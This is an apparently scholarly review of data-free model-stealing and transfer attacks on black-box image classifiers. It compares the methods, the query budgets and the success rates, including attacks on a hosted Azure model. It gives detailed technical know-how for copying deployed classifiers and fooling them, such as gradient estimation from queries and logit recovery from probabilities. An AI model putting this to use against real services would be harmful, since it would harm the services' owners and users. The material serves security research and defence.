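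Attack success fell more without the target's probabilities than without the real images. When the target returned only labels, the success rate fell from 59.71% to 28.42% on CIFAR-10 and by about 32 points on MNIST. BIM succeeded much less often on all three targets when it had to produce a specific wrong class. On CIFAR-10, targeted BIM succeeded 20.22% of the time with probabilities and 15.26% with labels only, compared with 17.43% for the baseline.

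The surrogate's architecture mattered even more. *DaST* repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment with three surrogates, all trained with access to the same VGG-16 target's output probabilities.

| Surrogate | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 6.87% | 93.13% | 56.14% |
| ResNet-18 | 17.97% | 31.70% | 10.04% |
| ResNet-50 | 39.63% | 59.71% | 29.10% |

Under BIM, VGG-13's success rate is 61 points higher than ResNet-18's. This may be because VGG-13 is a smaller version of the target's own design, but an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture could not count on choosing it. Similarity to the target also does not explain why VGG-13 was the worst surrogate under FGSM. There is no baseline for VGG-13 trained on real images, so its 93.13% cannot be compared with the result of using real data. On MNIST, where the three surrogates differed only in depth, BIM success stayed between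 92% and 96%.

Chance may account for some of these differences. According to the code page for *DaST*, CIFAR-10 training is unstable and results vary between machines even with fixed random seeds. One of the two runs logged there collapsed, while the other reached an 80% success rate. Kaede Shiohara, who re-implemented *DaST* for a university course in 2020, could not reproduce the MNIST results because the surrogate's accuracy stalled at around 40%. Later comparisons also give lower scores. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* reports 11.94% for label-only BIM on CIFAR-10, though with a much smaller budget of 150,000 queries.

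The generated images may also limit the method. *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black Box Attack* (2022) argues that a surrogate learns little about a target's decisions from images far from the decision boundary, especially when the target returns only labels. It found that DaST's success rate stopped improving in most cases where the generated images were relatively far from the boundary.

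### The Azure experiment and its price

The highest success rate, 98.35%, came from attacking the hosted classifier with label-only access. This target was the example model from an Azure tutorial, which the researchers deployed as a web service. It classified 91.93% of MNIST's test images correctly, a low score for that dataset. *DaST* doesn't identify the type of model, but the current version of Azure's tutorial on training and deploying an image classifier uses logistic regression. If the 2020 version did too, the target was a type of model that is especially easy to fool.

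Labels worked better than probabilities here, the reverse of the other two experiments. The simplicity of the target may also explain this result. *DaST* attributes it to overfitting by the surrogate that received probabilities. The experiment shows that the attack can work through a web interface, but it is weak evidence about commercial classifiers.

The label-only attack needed 20 million queries before its success rate levelled off, and the version that used probabilities needed 2 million. Prediction services charged one or two dollars per thousand queries around 2019, so 20 million queries would have cost $20,000 to $40,000. The earlier seed-image attack on Amazon's logistic regression reached a 96.19% success rate with 100 images and 800 queries. The two tests used different attacks and perturbations, but the results suggest that a few relevant images can greatly reduce the number of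 queries needed.

*DaST* also compares its surrogate with the "boundary attack", which uses no surrogate and instead queries the target repeatedly for each image. Given only the target's labels, this attack fooled the Azure model every time with perturbations of similar size, using about 671 queries per image. At that rate, 20 million queries would produce nearly 30,000 adversarial examples, so training a surrogate saves queries only if the attacker wants more than that. Training a surrogate may also be harder to trace, because the generator's queries all differ, while the boundary attack sends many variants of one picture.

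### What "data-free" leaves in place

The attacker needs no real data to train the surrogate, but still needs the image that the target is supposed to misclassify, because FGSM, BIM and PGD all alter an existing image. This is a modest requirement for an attacker who wants to disguise a particular image. In the experiments, the images came from the test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The attacker must also know how many classes the target has, because *DaST* builds one generator branch for each. *DST* (2022) calls this an unreasonable assumption for a fully data-free attack. The objection is strongest when the target returns only labels. If the target returned a probability for every class, the attacker could count the classes from the first response, but with labels the attacker sees only the classes that its queries happen to trigger, and random queries may trigger very few. When Micaelli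 and Storkey gave 1,000 images of uniform noise to each of five CIFAR-10 networks, the networks classified most of them as birds or frogs.

The generator's output must also fit the target's input. The released code for *DaST* produces 28-by-28-pixel images for MNIST, so attacking a CIFAR-10 model requires changing the generator to produce 32-by-32-pixel images.

Finally, the attacker has to decide when to stop training. The algorithm in *DaST* monitors the surrogate's accuracy and the attack's success rate, both of which require real images to measure. Recent methods have the same problem. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) tracked a surrogate that an earlier leading method was training to copy a CIFAR-10 target. The surrogate's accuracy fluctuated unpredictably during the attack, and was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. Without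 real test images, an attacker could not tell which version to keep.

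## How does the generator learn when the target gives no gradients?

In adversarial distillation, the generator's loss L depends on the target's output. To update the generator's weights θ, the attacker needs the gradient of that loss, which has two factors for a generated image x:

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂x) · (∂x/∂θ)

The gradient of the generator's loss with respect to its weights is the product of two factors. The first is how the loss changes with each pixel value, and the second is how the image changes with the generator's weights. The attacker can compute the second exactly, but part of the first requires differentiating through the target, whose weights the attacker can't see. DaST leaves that part out. Later methods estimate it with extra queries, substitute the surrogate's gradient, or train a second surrogate so that the generator's loss doesn't include the target.

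### Estimating the gradient from queries

*MAZE* and Truong and colleagues' DFME both estimate ∂L/∂x by changing the image slightly and querying the target again. This is zeroth-order estimation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives.

Suppose that the image has n pixel values and that g is the true gradient. The attacker picks a random direction u of length 1 and takes a small step h along it (0.001 in both papers). Over such a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so

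[L(x + hu) − L(x)] / h ≈ g · u

This number is the slope of the loss along u. Multiplying it by u gives a vector that points in the direction of increasing loss. Averaged over all possible directions, (g · u)u equals g/n, because each direction captures only a small part of the gradient. The attacker therefore multiplies by n, and averages over m random directions to reduce the noise:

ĝ = (1/m) · Σᵢ n · {[L(x + huᵢ) − L(x)] / h} · uᵢ

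Each image needs one query for L(x) and one for each of the m directions, or m + 1 in total. With m = 10, one generator update on a batch of 256 images takes 256 × 11 = 2,816 queries.

The attacker could estimate the gradient with respect to the generator's weights directly, but there are millions of them, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. For the same number of queries, the estimate is more accurate for the image because it has fewer dimensions. Both methods apply the small steps just before the generator's last operation, which maps every value into the permitted range, so no query falls outside it.

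The estimate is still very crude. The cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a CIFAR-10 image, the similarity between the estimate ĝ and the true gradient g is typically around √(m/3,072), which is 0.02 for m = 1 direction and 0.06 for m = 10. But the estimate points uphill, because if a step along u lowers the loss, the difference is negative and the estimate points along −u. To check that pointing uphill is what matters, Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate at random half the time, and the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 never rose above 20%.

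More directions give a better gradient estimate but leave fewer queries for training the surrogate. Both methods update the surrogate five times for each generator update, so generator updates use 2 of every 7 queries at m = 1 and 11 of every 16 at m = 10. Truong and colleagues reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10 million queries at m = 1, but needed 20 million at m = 10. *MAZE*, however, reports that ten directions worked better than one or five on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, while fewer directions worked better on simpler datasets.

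Better gradients would not help much. When *MAZE* gave the generator the target's true gradients, the surrogate's accuracy rose by only 3.8% on average, and the difference was negligible at the full budget of 30 million queries. Storing the target's answers and repeatedly retraining the surrogate on them raised accuracy more, by 7.3% on average, and required no extra queries.

The table gives the surrogate's accuracy on real test images, with the target's accuracy in brackets.

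| Target's dataset | MAZE, 30 million queries | DFME |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 82.9% (91.0%) | not tested |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.3% (95.3%) | 95.2% (96.2%), 2 million queries |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 88.3% (97.4%) | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% (92.3%) | 88.1% (95.5%), 20 million queries |

MAZE's CIFAR-10 result is in some doubt. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce it without access to the code and reached only 45.6% accuracy, though on a different target. Their own query counts leave out queries used to tune the method, and they warn that accuracy can be sensitive to its settings. Both papers evaluate the surrogate by its accuracy, and Truong and colleagues ran no transfer test.

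### Recovering logits, and why labels are not enough

MAZE measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To avoid its fading gradient, DFME uses absolute differences, as Fang and colleagues did, and adds them up over the classes (the L1 loss). It applies this loss to the logits, the raw scores vᵢ that a network converts into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

Truong and colleagues compared the two losses in their own method. The L1 loss raised accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.7% to 95.2% on SVHN.

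Prediction services usually return probabilities, so the attacker has to work backwards. Taking the logarithm gives

log pᵢ = vᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

The last term is the same for every class but varies from image to image. Subtracting the average log-probability from each log-probability removes this term and leaves each logit minus the average logit. In the three networks that Truong and colleagues examined, the average logit was almost exactly zero, so this recovers the true logits almost perfectly.

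For example, logits of (2, 0, −2) give probabilities of about (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). The logarithms of these probabilities are (−0.143, −2.143, −4.143), with an average of −2.143. Subtracting this average from each logarithm recovers the original logits. Without this correction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 73.2%.

None of this works if the target returns only its top label. A label is equivalent to a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for the others, and the logarithm of 0 is not finite. The gradient estimate fails too, because a step of 0.001 almost never changes the label. The target then contributes nothing to the difference L(x + hu) − L(x), which leaves only a noisy estimate of the surrogate's own gradient. The attacker could have computed that gradient exactly without any queries. When a step does change the label, dividing by 0.001 makes the estimate very large.

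In *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023) adapted DFME to work with only the target's labels, using a more suitable loss. DFME's accuracy fell from 88.10% to 68.40% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.46% to 6.91% on CIFAR-100.

Some targets return not only probabilities but also explanations that show how strongly each pixel value affected the answer. The simplest such explanation is the gradient itself. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) describes an attack called MEGEX that uses these gradients directly to update the generator. The attacker then doesn't have to estimate them, which eliminates many of the queries.

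### Using the surrogate's gradient instead

*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) introduces DFMS-HL, a method for label-only access that trains the generator without querying the target. DFMS-HL uses the surrogate's output, which the attacker can differentiate, as a substitute for the target's in the generator's loss.

DaST uses the surrogate's gradient to train the generator to find images on which the surrogate and target disagree. DFMS-HL instead trains the generator towards two other goals. The first is to make its images resemble a set of reference images, which may be unrelated photographs or computer-drawn shapes. A discriminator, a separate network that learns to tell generated images from reference images, provides this part of the loss without involving the target.

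The second goal is that the images should cover all the classes evenly. For a batch of images, let αⱼ be the average probability that the surrogate gives to class j. The class-diversity loss is

L_div = Σⱼ αⱼ · log αⱼ

With ten classes, this loss is lowest, at about −2.30, when every αⱼ is 0.1. It rises to 0 if the surrogate confidently puts the whole batch in one class. Adding the loss improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 6 points.

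The substitution works badly when the surrogate is a poor copy, so it is at its worst at the start of training. DFMS-HL therefore has a warm-up:

1. Train the generator to imitate the reference images.
2. Train a first surrogate with 50,000 queries, and use it to balance the generator's classes.
3. Train a new surrogate from scratch with another 50,000 queries.
4. Update the generator and the surrogate in turn until the query budget runs out.

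Problems can persist after the warm-up. If the surrogate classifies certain textures as trucks and the target classifies them as frogs, a batch may look balanced to the attacker even though the target would classify hardly any of its images as trucks. Two models can also assign an image the same class but respond differently to a small change in it, so their gradients may differ even when their labels match. Beetham and colleagues also point out that no part of the generator's loss rewards images on which the surrogate and target disagree.

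On CIFAR-10, Sanyal and colleagues' method, DFMS-HL, used 8 million label-only queries to a target with 95.59% accuracy. The surrogate reached 84.51% accuracy when the reference images were 50,000 random arrangements of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles. An earlier label-only method, ZSDB3KD, used 4 billion queries to reach 50.18% on a similar target, compared with 85.92% for DFMS-HL.

Sanyal and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-100 target whose accuracy was 78.52%. With 10 million queries, their surrogate reached 72.83%, which they take as evidence that its gradients are an effective replacement for the target's. But that surrogate used CIFAR-10 photographs as its reference images, and with drawn shapes the accuracy was 43.56%. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to depend on the reference images, and CIFAR-10 photographs are unusually close to those of CIFAR-100. These experiments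 compare accuracy, and in this group of papers Beetham and colleagues are the first to report transfer results for the method.

### Training two surrogates

Dual Students (Beetham et al., 2023) and *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen et al., 2023) restore the search for disagreement without the target's gradient. Each trains two surrogates on the same queries, starting from different random weights. The generator then learns to produce images on which the two surrogates disagree.

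This works because two different answers cannot both match the target's. If S₁, S₂ and T are the outputs of the two surrogates and the target for the same image, the triangle inequality gives

‖S₁ − S₂‖ ≤ ‖S₁ − T‖ + ‖S₂ − T‖

Suppose one surrogate returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for an image and the other returns (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The absolute differences add up to 0.8. Whatever the target returns, at least one surrogate must differ from it by 0.4 or more by the same measure, so that surrogate can learn from the image.

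The left side of the inequality contains only the two surrogates, and the attacker has the weights of both. The attacker can therefore backpropagate the disagreement through the surrogates to the image and into the generator, without passing through the target. The attacker queries the target only for labels or probabilities to train the surrogates on.

However, both surrogates can give the same wrong answer for an image, in which case the generator is not rewarded for producing it. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that training could in theory get stuck this way, although they did not see it happen. The two surrogates train on identical images, so they may well share some errors.

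Beetham and colleagues compared the image gradients from Dual Students and DFME with those the target's actual weights would give. Dual Students' gradients were closer with both kinds of access. It also reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 6.43 million queries, while DFME took 11.56 million. Dual Students trains its generator without querying the target, which cuts queries by 29%. The total reduction was 44%, so the remaining queries must also have been more useful.

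DisGUIDE adds the class-diversity loss from DFMS-HL and the reuse of stored answers from MAZE. It also turns an eighth of the generated images grey, which raised accuracy by about 2 points when the target returned only labels. When the target returned probabilities, DisGUIDE matched DFME's final CIFAR-10 accuracy after an average of 3.13 million queries instead of 20 million.

The next table compares the surrogates' accuracy, with the number of queries in brackets. The targets were about 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 78% on CIFAR-100. DFMS is Sanyal and colleagues' method, here with drawn shapes as reference images. The table includes its versions for targets that return probabilities and for targets that return labels.

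| Method | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, labels only | CIFAR-100, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 88.10% (20 million) | 68.40% (20 million) | 6.91% (20 million) |
| DFMS | 91.24% (20 million) | 84.51% (8 million) | 43.56% (10 million) |
| Dual Students | 91.34% (20 million) | 78.72% (20 million) | 9.77% (20 million) |
| DisGUIDE | 94.02% (20 million) | 87.93% (8 million) | 62.04% (10 million) |

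Dual Students and DisGUIDE share a central idea, but their label-only results on CIFAR-100 are 52 points apart. Dual Students attributes its weak result to its generator, which had no incentive to cover all 100 classes evenly. DisGUIDE includes that incentive, which probably explains much of the gap, but it also differs in its reuse of old answers and in its training settings. Its CIFAR-100 result also benefits from a surrogate with the same architecture as the target. Against a ResNet-34 target, DisGUIDE's ResNet-18 surrogates reached 58.72%.

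Rosenthal and colleagues report the accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs, rather than the peak, which an attacker could not identify. The peak was usually less than half a point higher, but about one point higher for CIFAR-10 with labels.

Beetham and colleagues also removed the need to know the number of classes in advance by adding an output to the surrogates whenever the target returned a new label. Label-only accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than 4 points, to 74.95%.

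### Which of these surrogates transfer?

Rosenthal and colleagues did not test transfer, but Beetham and colleagues tested it for their own surrogates and those of DFME and DFMS. They attacked a CIFAR-10 target with perturbations of at most 3/255, because with larger ones the attacks succeeded nearly every time and the differences between the methods disappeared. The table gives success rates for PGD.

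| Model used to compute the examples | Untargeted, probabilities | Untargeted, labels only | Targeted, probabilities | Targeted, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 83.59% | 54.71% | 51.97% | 31.49% |
| DFMS | 81.97% | 72.40% | 52.64% | 39.95% |
| Dual Students | 91.04% | 62.21% | 61.96% | 33.39% |
| DFMS, then Dual Students | 81.04% | 73.08% | 51.38% | 42.53% |

For comparison, a surrogate trained on the target's own dataset, without querying the target, succeeded 55.01% of the time in untargeted attacks and 28.33% in targeted ones. A white-box attack on the target reached 96.78% and 76.32%.

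When the target returned probabilities, all the data-free surrogates did far better than the one trained on real data. Untargeted attacks from Dual Students came within 6 points of the white-box attack, but targeted ones fell 14 points short of it. Beetham and colleagues attribute the data-free surrogates' advantage to their millions of queries, which pull the surrogate's gradients towards the target's. As in the DaST experiments, the comparison favours the data-free methods because only they could query the target.

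The results with labels show that accuracy does not reliably predict transfer. The DFMS surrogate was 79.61% accurate and the Dual Students surrogate 78.72%, yet their untargeted success rates differed by 10 points. Training the DFMS surrogate further with the Dual Students method raised its accuracy by more than 5 points but its success rate by less than 1. DisGUIDE's lead in accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how well its surrogates would transfer.

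With the one-step attack, FGSM, examples computed on the Dual Students surrogate fooled the target 62.35% of the time, compared with only 45.00% for examples computed on the target itself. Beetham and colleagues suggest that the target's gradient is noisier than the surrogate's, which hurts an attack that takes only one step.

### Cheaper label-only attacks

Millions of queries are expensive and easy to notice, so recent work has concentrated on smaller query budgets, to which the earlier methods are poorly suited. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, for example, allows each method it compares only 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10. One round of MAZE at its usual settings takes 2,048 queries, so MAZE can complete only two rounds within this budget.

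*CaBaGe* (2024) uses several generators and sends the target only selected images. Under DisGUIDE's larger budgets, it improved on DisGUIDE's best label-only accuracy by 1.35% on CIFAR-10 and 5.73% on CIFAR-100, without being told the number of classes. With limited budgets, it did better than DisGUIDE on all seven datasets tested.

The largest saving in queries for a label-only attack without real data comes from *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025). Its attack used 45,000 queries and finished 6% to 9.5% behind in accuracy compared with two earlier attacks that used 8 million. The researchers measured transfer for some variants of their attack but declined to compare the scores with those in other papers because each paper tests transfer differently.

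Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, reduced the number of queries to 2,000 by searching among the images that a ready-made generator can produce. Their surrogate agreed with an SVHN target on 52.1% of images, over 16% better than generators trained from scratch. They say the target returns only labels, but the search they describe needs probabilities, because it looks for images on which the target's probabilities are most evenly spread. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) uses no trained generator. It starts from random noise, uses zeroth-order estimates to turn the noise into images for each class, and then trains the surrogate in a separate stage. It also relies on the target's confidence scores.

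A different line of research uses labels to calculate the target's weights instead of training an imitation. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) builds on a 2025 method that traces a network's internal structure from the points where its label changes. Its copies of MNIST and FashionMNIST classifiers gave the same labels as the originals more than 98% of the time. The classifiers had four or six hidden layers of just 16 units each, making them much smaller than the ResNets that the generator-based methods attack.

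## Why does generator training collapse, and what fixes it?

A generator can stop producing useful images long before the attacker runs out of queries. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed this in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2022) by plotting how two earlier methods behaved during training.

In DaST, whose generator treats the target's output as constant, both losses swung sharply throughout training. The surrogate's accuracy stayed near 10%, no better than guessing, and the attack success rate gradually fell. DFME, which estimates the target's gradient from extra queries, trained more smoothly. Its surrogate's loss settled near zero, but accuracy stopped rising while it was still low. The loss was low because the generator no longer produced images on which the surrogate and target disagreed, although they still disagreed on many real images.

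### Mode collapse and forgetting

One cause is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. A loss that rewards disagreement does not prevent this, because it is averaged over a batch. If the two models disagree by 0.5 on one image, the average is 0.5 for a batch of 256 near-copies of it, the same as for 256 quite different images that each have a disagreement of 0.5. The near-copies use just as many queries, but the surrogate learns little more from them than from a single image.

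Training can also fail because the images change too much from one batch to the next, even when each batch is varied. *Momentum Adversarial Distillation* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three classes, where the teacher assigns probability 1 to class 1 for an image. The generator can maximise disagreement with an image that the student assigns to class 2 or with one that it assigns to class 3, and may jump between these solutions from one update to the next. With 1,000 classes, there are at least 999 such solutions. After each jump, the student trains on different images and forgets what it learned from the old ones.

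To reduce forgetting, Do and colleagues keep a second copy of the generator, whose weights θ̃ are a moving average of the generator's weights θ:

θ̃ₜ = 0.95 · θ̃ₜ₋₁ + 0.05 · θₜ

The student trains on images from both the generator and a copy of it that changes slowly and so keeps producing older kinds of image. Compared with Micaelli and Storkey's method under the same settings, using both raised the student's accuracy from 62.59% to 64.05% on CIFAR-100 and from 41.23% to 45.48% on ImageNet. Storing 8,192 old images and reusing them helped less on ImageNet and slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. Training on the slow copy alone failed because the student soon matched the teacher on the copy's images and stopped learning.

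In these compression experiments, the generator can use the teacher's exact gradients. Poor gradient estimates are therefore not the only cause of forgetting, and a black-box attacker with better estimates would still face it.

### Giving the generator a different goal

Zhang and colleagues stopped training the generator to find disagreement. Each epoch of their method has four steps:

1. Start a new generator with random weights.
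2. Train it briefly to produce images that the surrogate confidently assigns to randomly chosen classes, and save the images. This requires no queries.
3. Send the saved images to the target and record its answers.
4. Train the surrogate on those answers, with extra weight on two kinds of image.

Because the generator starts afresh every epoch, a collapsed one cannot spoil the rest of the attack. Its loss is

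L_G = CE(S(x), ŷ) + α · L_H

The first term is the cross-entropy between the surrogate's output S(x) and the chosen class ŷ. As in DFMS-HL, the surrogate stands in for the target. Zhang and colleagues smooth the label slightly, giving the other classes a small probability, to encourage variety within each class.

The second term, an entropy term that balances the classes, is the class-diversity loss of DFMS-HL divided by the number of classes.

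Disagreement returns in the surrogate's loss, where it decides how much each image counts. Let d be the distance between the two models' outputs for an image x, and let x̂ be an adversarial example that the attacker computes from x with PGD on the surrogate. Then

L_S = d + d · [the models give x different labels] + d · [the models give x̂ the same label]

Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose d is 0.4, the target labels x "cat" and the surrogate labels it "dog". The image then contributes 0.8. If both models label x̂ "frog", it contributes 1.2.

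The first bracket gives extra weight to images that lie between the two models' decision boundaries. The second selects images whose adversarial examples already transfer. Zhang and colleagues reason that the boundaries are close together near such images, so weighting them more keeps the surrogate moving in the right direction. Checking the second bracket requires another query to get the target's output for x̂.

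On CIFAR-10, with 250,000 label-only queries and a perturbation budget of 8/255, untargeted BIM succeeded 99.22% of the time, compared with 42.07% with a label-only adaptation of DFME and 34.43% with DaST. The gap was wider for targeted attacks, where the rates were 76.95%, 18.32% and 7.81%, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues write that the earlier methods inevitably collapse even with unlimited queries, but their own results contradict this. Their method reached a 98.0% success rate with 60,000 queries, and DFME reached 97.8% when they gave it far more (4 million in their plot, 400 million in their text). DFME therefore fails at small budgets at least partly because it is slow.

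The next table shows untargeted success rates when the researchers removed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.13% | 99.26% | 94.36% |
| Without the entropy term L_H | 72.45% | 93.78% | 90.16% |
| Without extra weight on disagreement | 73.69% | 96.02% | 91.58% |
| Without extra weight on transferring images | 74.06% | 97.34% | 90.12% |

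Each part adds 2 to 6 points, while the lead over DFME on CIFAR-10 is more than 50 points. Most of that lead probably comes from things all four versions share, such as the generator's new goal, the restarts and the generator's architecture. The ablation doesn't measure how much each of these contributes.

The method also did well against the Azure tutorial model that DaST had attacked. BIM reached a 100% success rate after 9,200 queries, when the surrogate's accuracy was 89.11% and the target's was 91.80%. That is 0.46% of the 2 million queries that DaST used with probabilities. With 10,000 queries, DaST's success rate was 74.16% with labels and 78.91% with probabilities. The reduction in queries is impressive, but the target is a simple digit classifier, and Zhang and colleagues used a generous perturbation budget of 32/255.

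### Should images of different classes be far apart or close together?

Researchers agree that the generator should cover every class, but not on where its images should lie within each class. In 2021, Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *Delving into Data*, argued for broad variety with clear differences between classes. They added four components to a basic generator:

- **Class control.** The generator learns a vector for each class and uses it to scale and shift its internal features.
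- **Reconstruction.** Another network tries to recover the random noise and the class from the finished image. If the generator turned different noise into the same image, this would be impossible, so the loss directly penalises mode collapse.
- **Class separation.** A loss pushes the surrogate's outputs for images of different classes apart.
- **Adversarial examples.** The attacker runs PGD on the generated images and adds the results to the training data, because they tend to lie near the decision boundary.

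The table shows untargeted success rates as Wang and colleagues added the components in turn, with access to the target's probabilities.

| Version | MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic generator | 29.42% | 8.27% |
| + class control | 49.18% | 21.38% |
| + reconstruction | 55.21% | 26.31% |
| + class separation | 62.82% | 31.27% |
| + adversarial examples | 66.31% | 35.48% |

Class control helped most on both datasets, but this may depend on the order in which the components were added, since each later component could only improve on what the earlier ones had achieved.

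Wang and colleagues also trained a surrogate on the target's own training images. Attacks made with it fooled the same MNIST target only 41.36% of the time, which they attribute to the limited number and variety of real images. Like DaST's baseline, this result doesn't show that a generated image is more useful than a real one.

In *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black Box Attack* (2022), Sun, Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, wanted images of different classes to be similar, so that the images lie near the decision boundary. Their similarity loss measures the gap between the surrogate's raw score for the requested class and its highest score for any other class. If the requested class is "cat", an image that scores 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" has a gap of 4. An image that scores 3 and 2.8 has a gap of only 0.2, so its similarity loss is lower. A separate cross-entropy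 loss keeps the score for "cat" the highest.

Similarity alone could put every cat image near the boundary with dogs, and the surrogate would learn nothing about the boundary between cats and frogs. A diversity loss therefore spreads the images of each class evenly across its boundaries with the other classes. For the images of one class, it adds up the probabilities that the surrogate gives to each of the other classes and penalises differences between these totals.

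The third part of the method limits where the generator searches. Sun and colleagues add a discriminator that compares generated images with a small proxy dataset of real ones, much as Sanyal and colleagues did with their reference images. For CIFAR-10 they used 4,000 photographs of either birds or places. They say these share almost no content with the target's data, although birds are one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The place photographs worked slightly better.

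Sun and colleagues adopted this idea after a plain generative adversarial network (GAN) did surprisingly well. A GAN trains a generator only to produce images that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones, and doesn't reward disagreement between surrogate and target. Even so, images from a GAN that imitated the proxy data could give a higher attack success rate than DaST. Sun and colleagues suggest that DaST wastes its training budget searching the space of all possible images.

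Their ablation used a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 as the target and photographs of places as proxy data. When the attack could use the target's output probabilities, the generator with class control alone gave an untargeted success rate of 18.60%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 28.59%. Adding either the similarity or the diversity loss to that setup gave about 50%, and adding both gave 77.54%. With only the target's labels, the full method reached 75.00%.

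Sun and colleagues conclude that similarity between classes matters more than diversity within them. But the two losses were only about 1 point apart when the target returned probabilities and 4 points apart when it returned labels. The much larger gain from combining them suggests that the surrogate needs images that are both close to the boundary and spread along its whole length.

This makes the dispute with Wang and colleagues narrower than it appears. Class separation keeps the generated images away from the decision boundary, but the adversarial examples then return images near the boundary to the training data. Zhang and colleagues likewise generate confident images, then give extra weight to those the models disagree on. All three methods train on images from every class and emphasise the boundary at some stage.

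The evidence doesn't show whether the generator itself should be trained to produce images near the decision boundary. Sun and colleagues report a much higher success rate than Wang and colleagues on the same type of CIFAR-10 target (77.54% against 42.31%), but their generator also had real images to imitate. Neither group tested the other's loss within its own method. A direct test would swap the similarity and separation losses and keep everything else fixed.

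The follow-up *STDatav2* protects against a collapsed generator more directly, by training the surrogate on the proxy images as well as the generated ones. The problem remains open. *Power of Diversity* (2025) argues that existing generators produce too little variety, especially for complex targets, and *KOEnsAttack* (2025) lists diverse training images as one of two core challenges, along with transfer itself. Small query budgets make collapse more likely. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* found that the generators of DFME and DisGUIDE both collapsed into similar noisy patterns when data were scarce.

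### Adapting the surrogate's structure

*DST* still trains the generator and surrogate against each other over how much the surrogate disagrees with the target, but it changes the surrogate. A shallow network may be unable to copy a complex target, and a very deep one may be needlessly hard to train if the target is simple. The attacker can't tell which case applies.

The method starts with a ResNet, whose blocks each add their output to their input. Such a network still works if it skips some blocks. *DST* places a small gate before each block. The gate averages the incoming features, passes them through one layer of weights, and outputs 1 to run the block or 0 to skip it. *DST* trains the gates together with the rest of the surrogate.

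A second change trains the surrogate to match the distances between the target's outputs. For every pair of images in a batch, the loss penalises any difference between the distance separating the target's two outputs and the distance separating the surrogate's. It also penalises differences on single images. If the target returns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) for two images, its outputs are 0.14 apart. A surrogate that returns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) for the same images has outputs 0.99 apart, so it is penalised. The generator's loss uses the same measure, and *DST* reports that this spreads the generated images more evenly. The evidence is a plot of 3,000 images.

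On MNIST, with access to the target's output probabilities, untargeted attacks using a basic version of the method succeeded 30.82% of the time. Replacing the squared difference between outputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence raised this to 48.99%. Then adding the pairwise distances raised it to 59.32%, and adding the gates raised it to 70.48%. The simple change of loss function helped more than either of the method's two new ideas.

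The gates also made the choice of network less important. Across four sizes of ResNet, success against this target ranged from 47.80% to 59.41% without the gates and from 68.81% to 70.48% with them. ResNet-101, the largest of the four, skipped 92% of its blocks.

The surrogate's architecture may explain some of the disagreement between papers over which generator is best. Against a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, *Delving into Data* reports success rates of 32.45% for DaST and 42.31% for its own method, both with a VGG-13 surrogate. *DST* repeats the comparison with ResNet-34 surrogates, and there DaST has the higher rate, 56.25% to 53.91%.

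*DST* still needed 9 million queries to reach a 95.02% success rate against the Azure tutorial model. That is less than half of DaST's 20 million, but nearly a thousand times as many as Zhang and colleagues needed for 100%. The comparison with Zhang and colleagues is rough because the two experiments used different surrogates and perturbation limits, but it suggests that changing the generator's goal saves far more queries than improving the surrogate.

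### Slowing the change with meta-learning

In MetaDFME (2025), Nguyen and colleagues tried to limit how much the generated images change between rounds. They kept the two surrogates from Rosenthal and colleagues' DisGUIDE and added meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt to a new task in a few further steps. The task in each round is still to find images on which the current surrogates disagree.

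MetaDFME has a base generator with weights θ, and each round has four steps:

1. Copy the base generator.
2. Take two gradient steps on the copy, to increase disagreement between the surrogates and balance the classes. Call the new weights θ̂.
3. Move the base generator part of the way towards the copy: θ ← θ + r(θ̂ − θ), where r sets the size of the move.
4. Generate images with the copy, query the target for labels, and train the surrogates on these images and on stored older ones.

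The third step resembles the moving average of Do and colleagues, since the new θ is a weighted average of the old θ and θ̂. But in their method, the fast generator continues training from its latest weights and can drift far. In MetaDFME, each copy starts from the slow base generator and takes only two steps, so it can't move far from what the surrogates have already trained on. Nguyen and colleagues hope that the base generator learns features that stay useful from round to round, but say that more work is needed to identify them.

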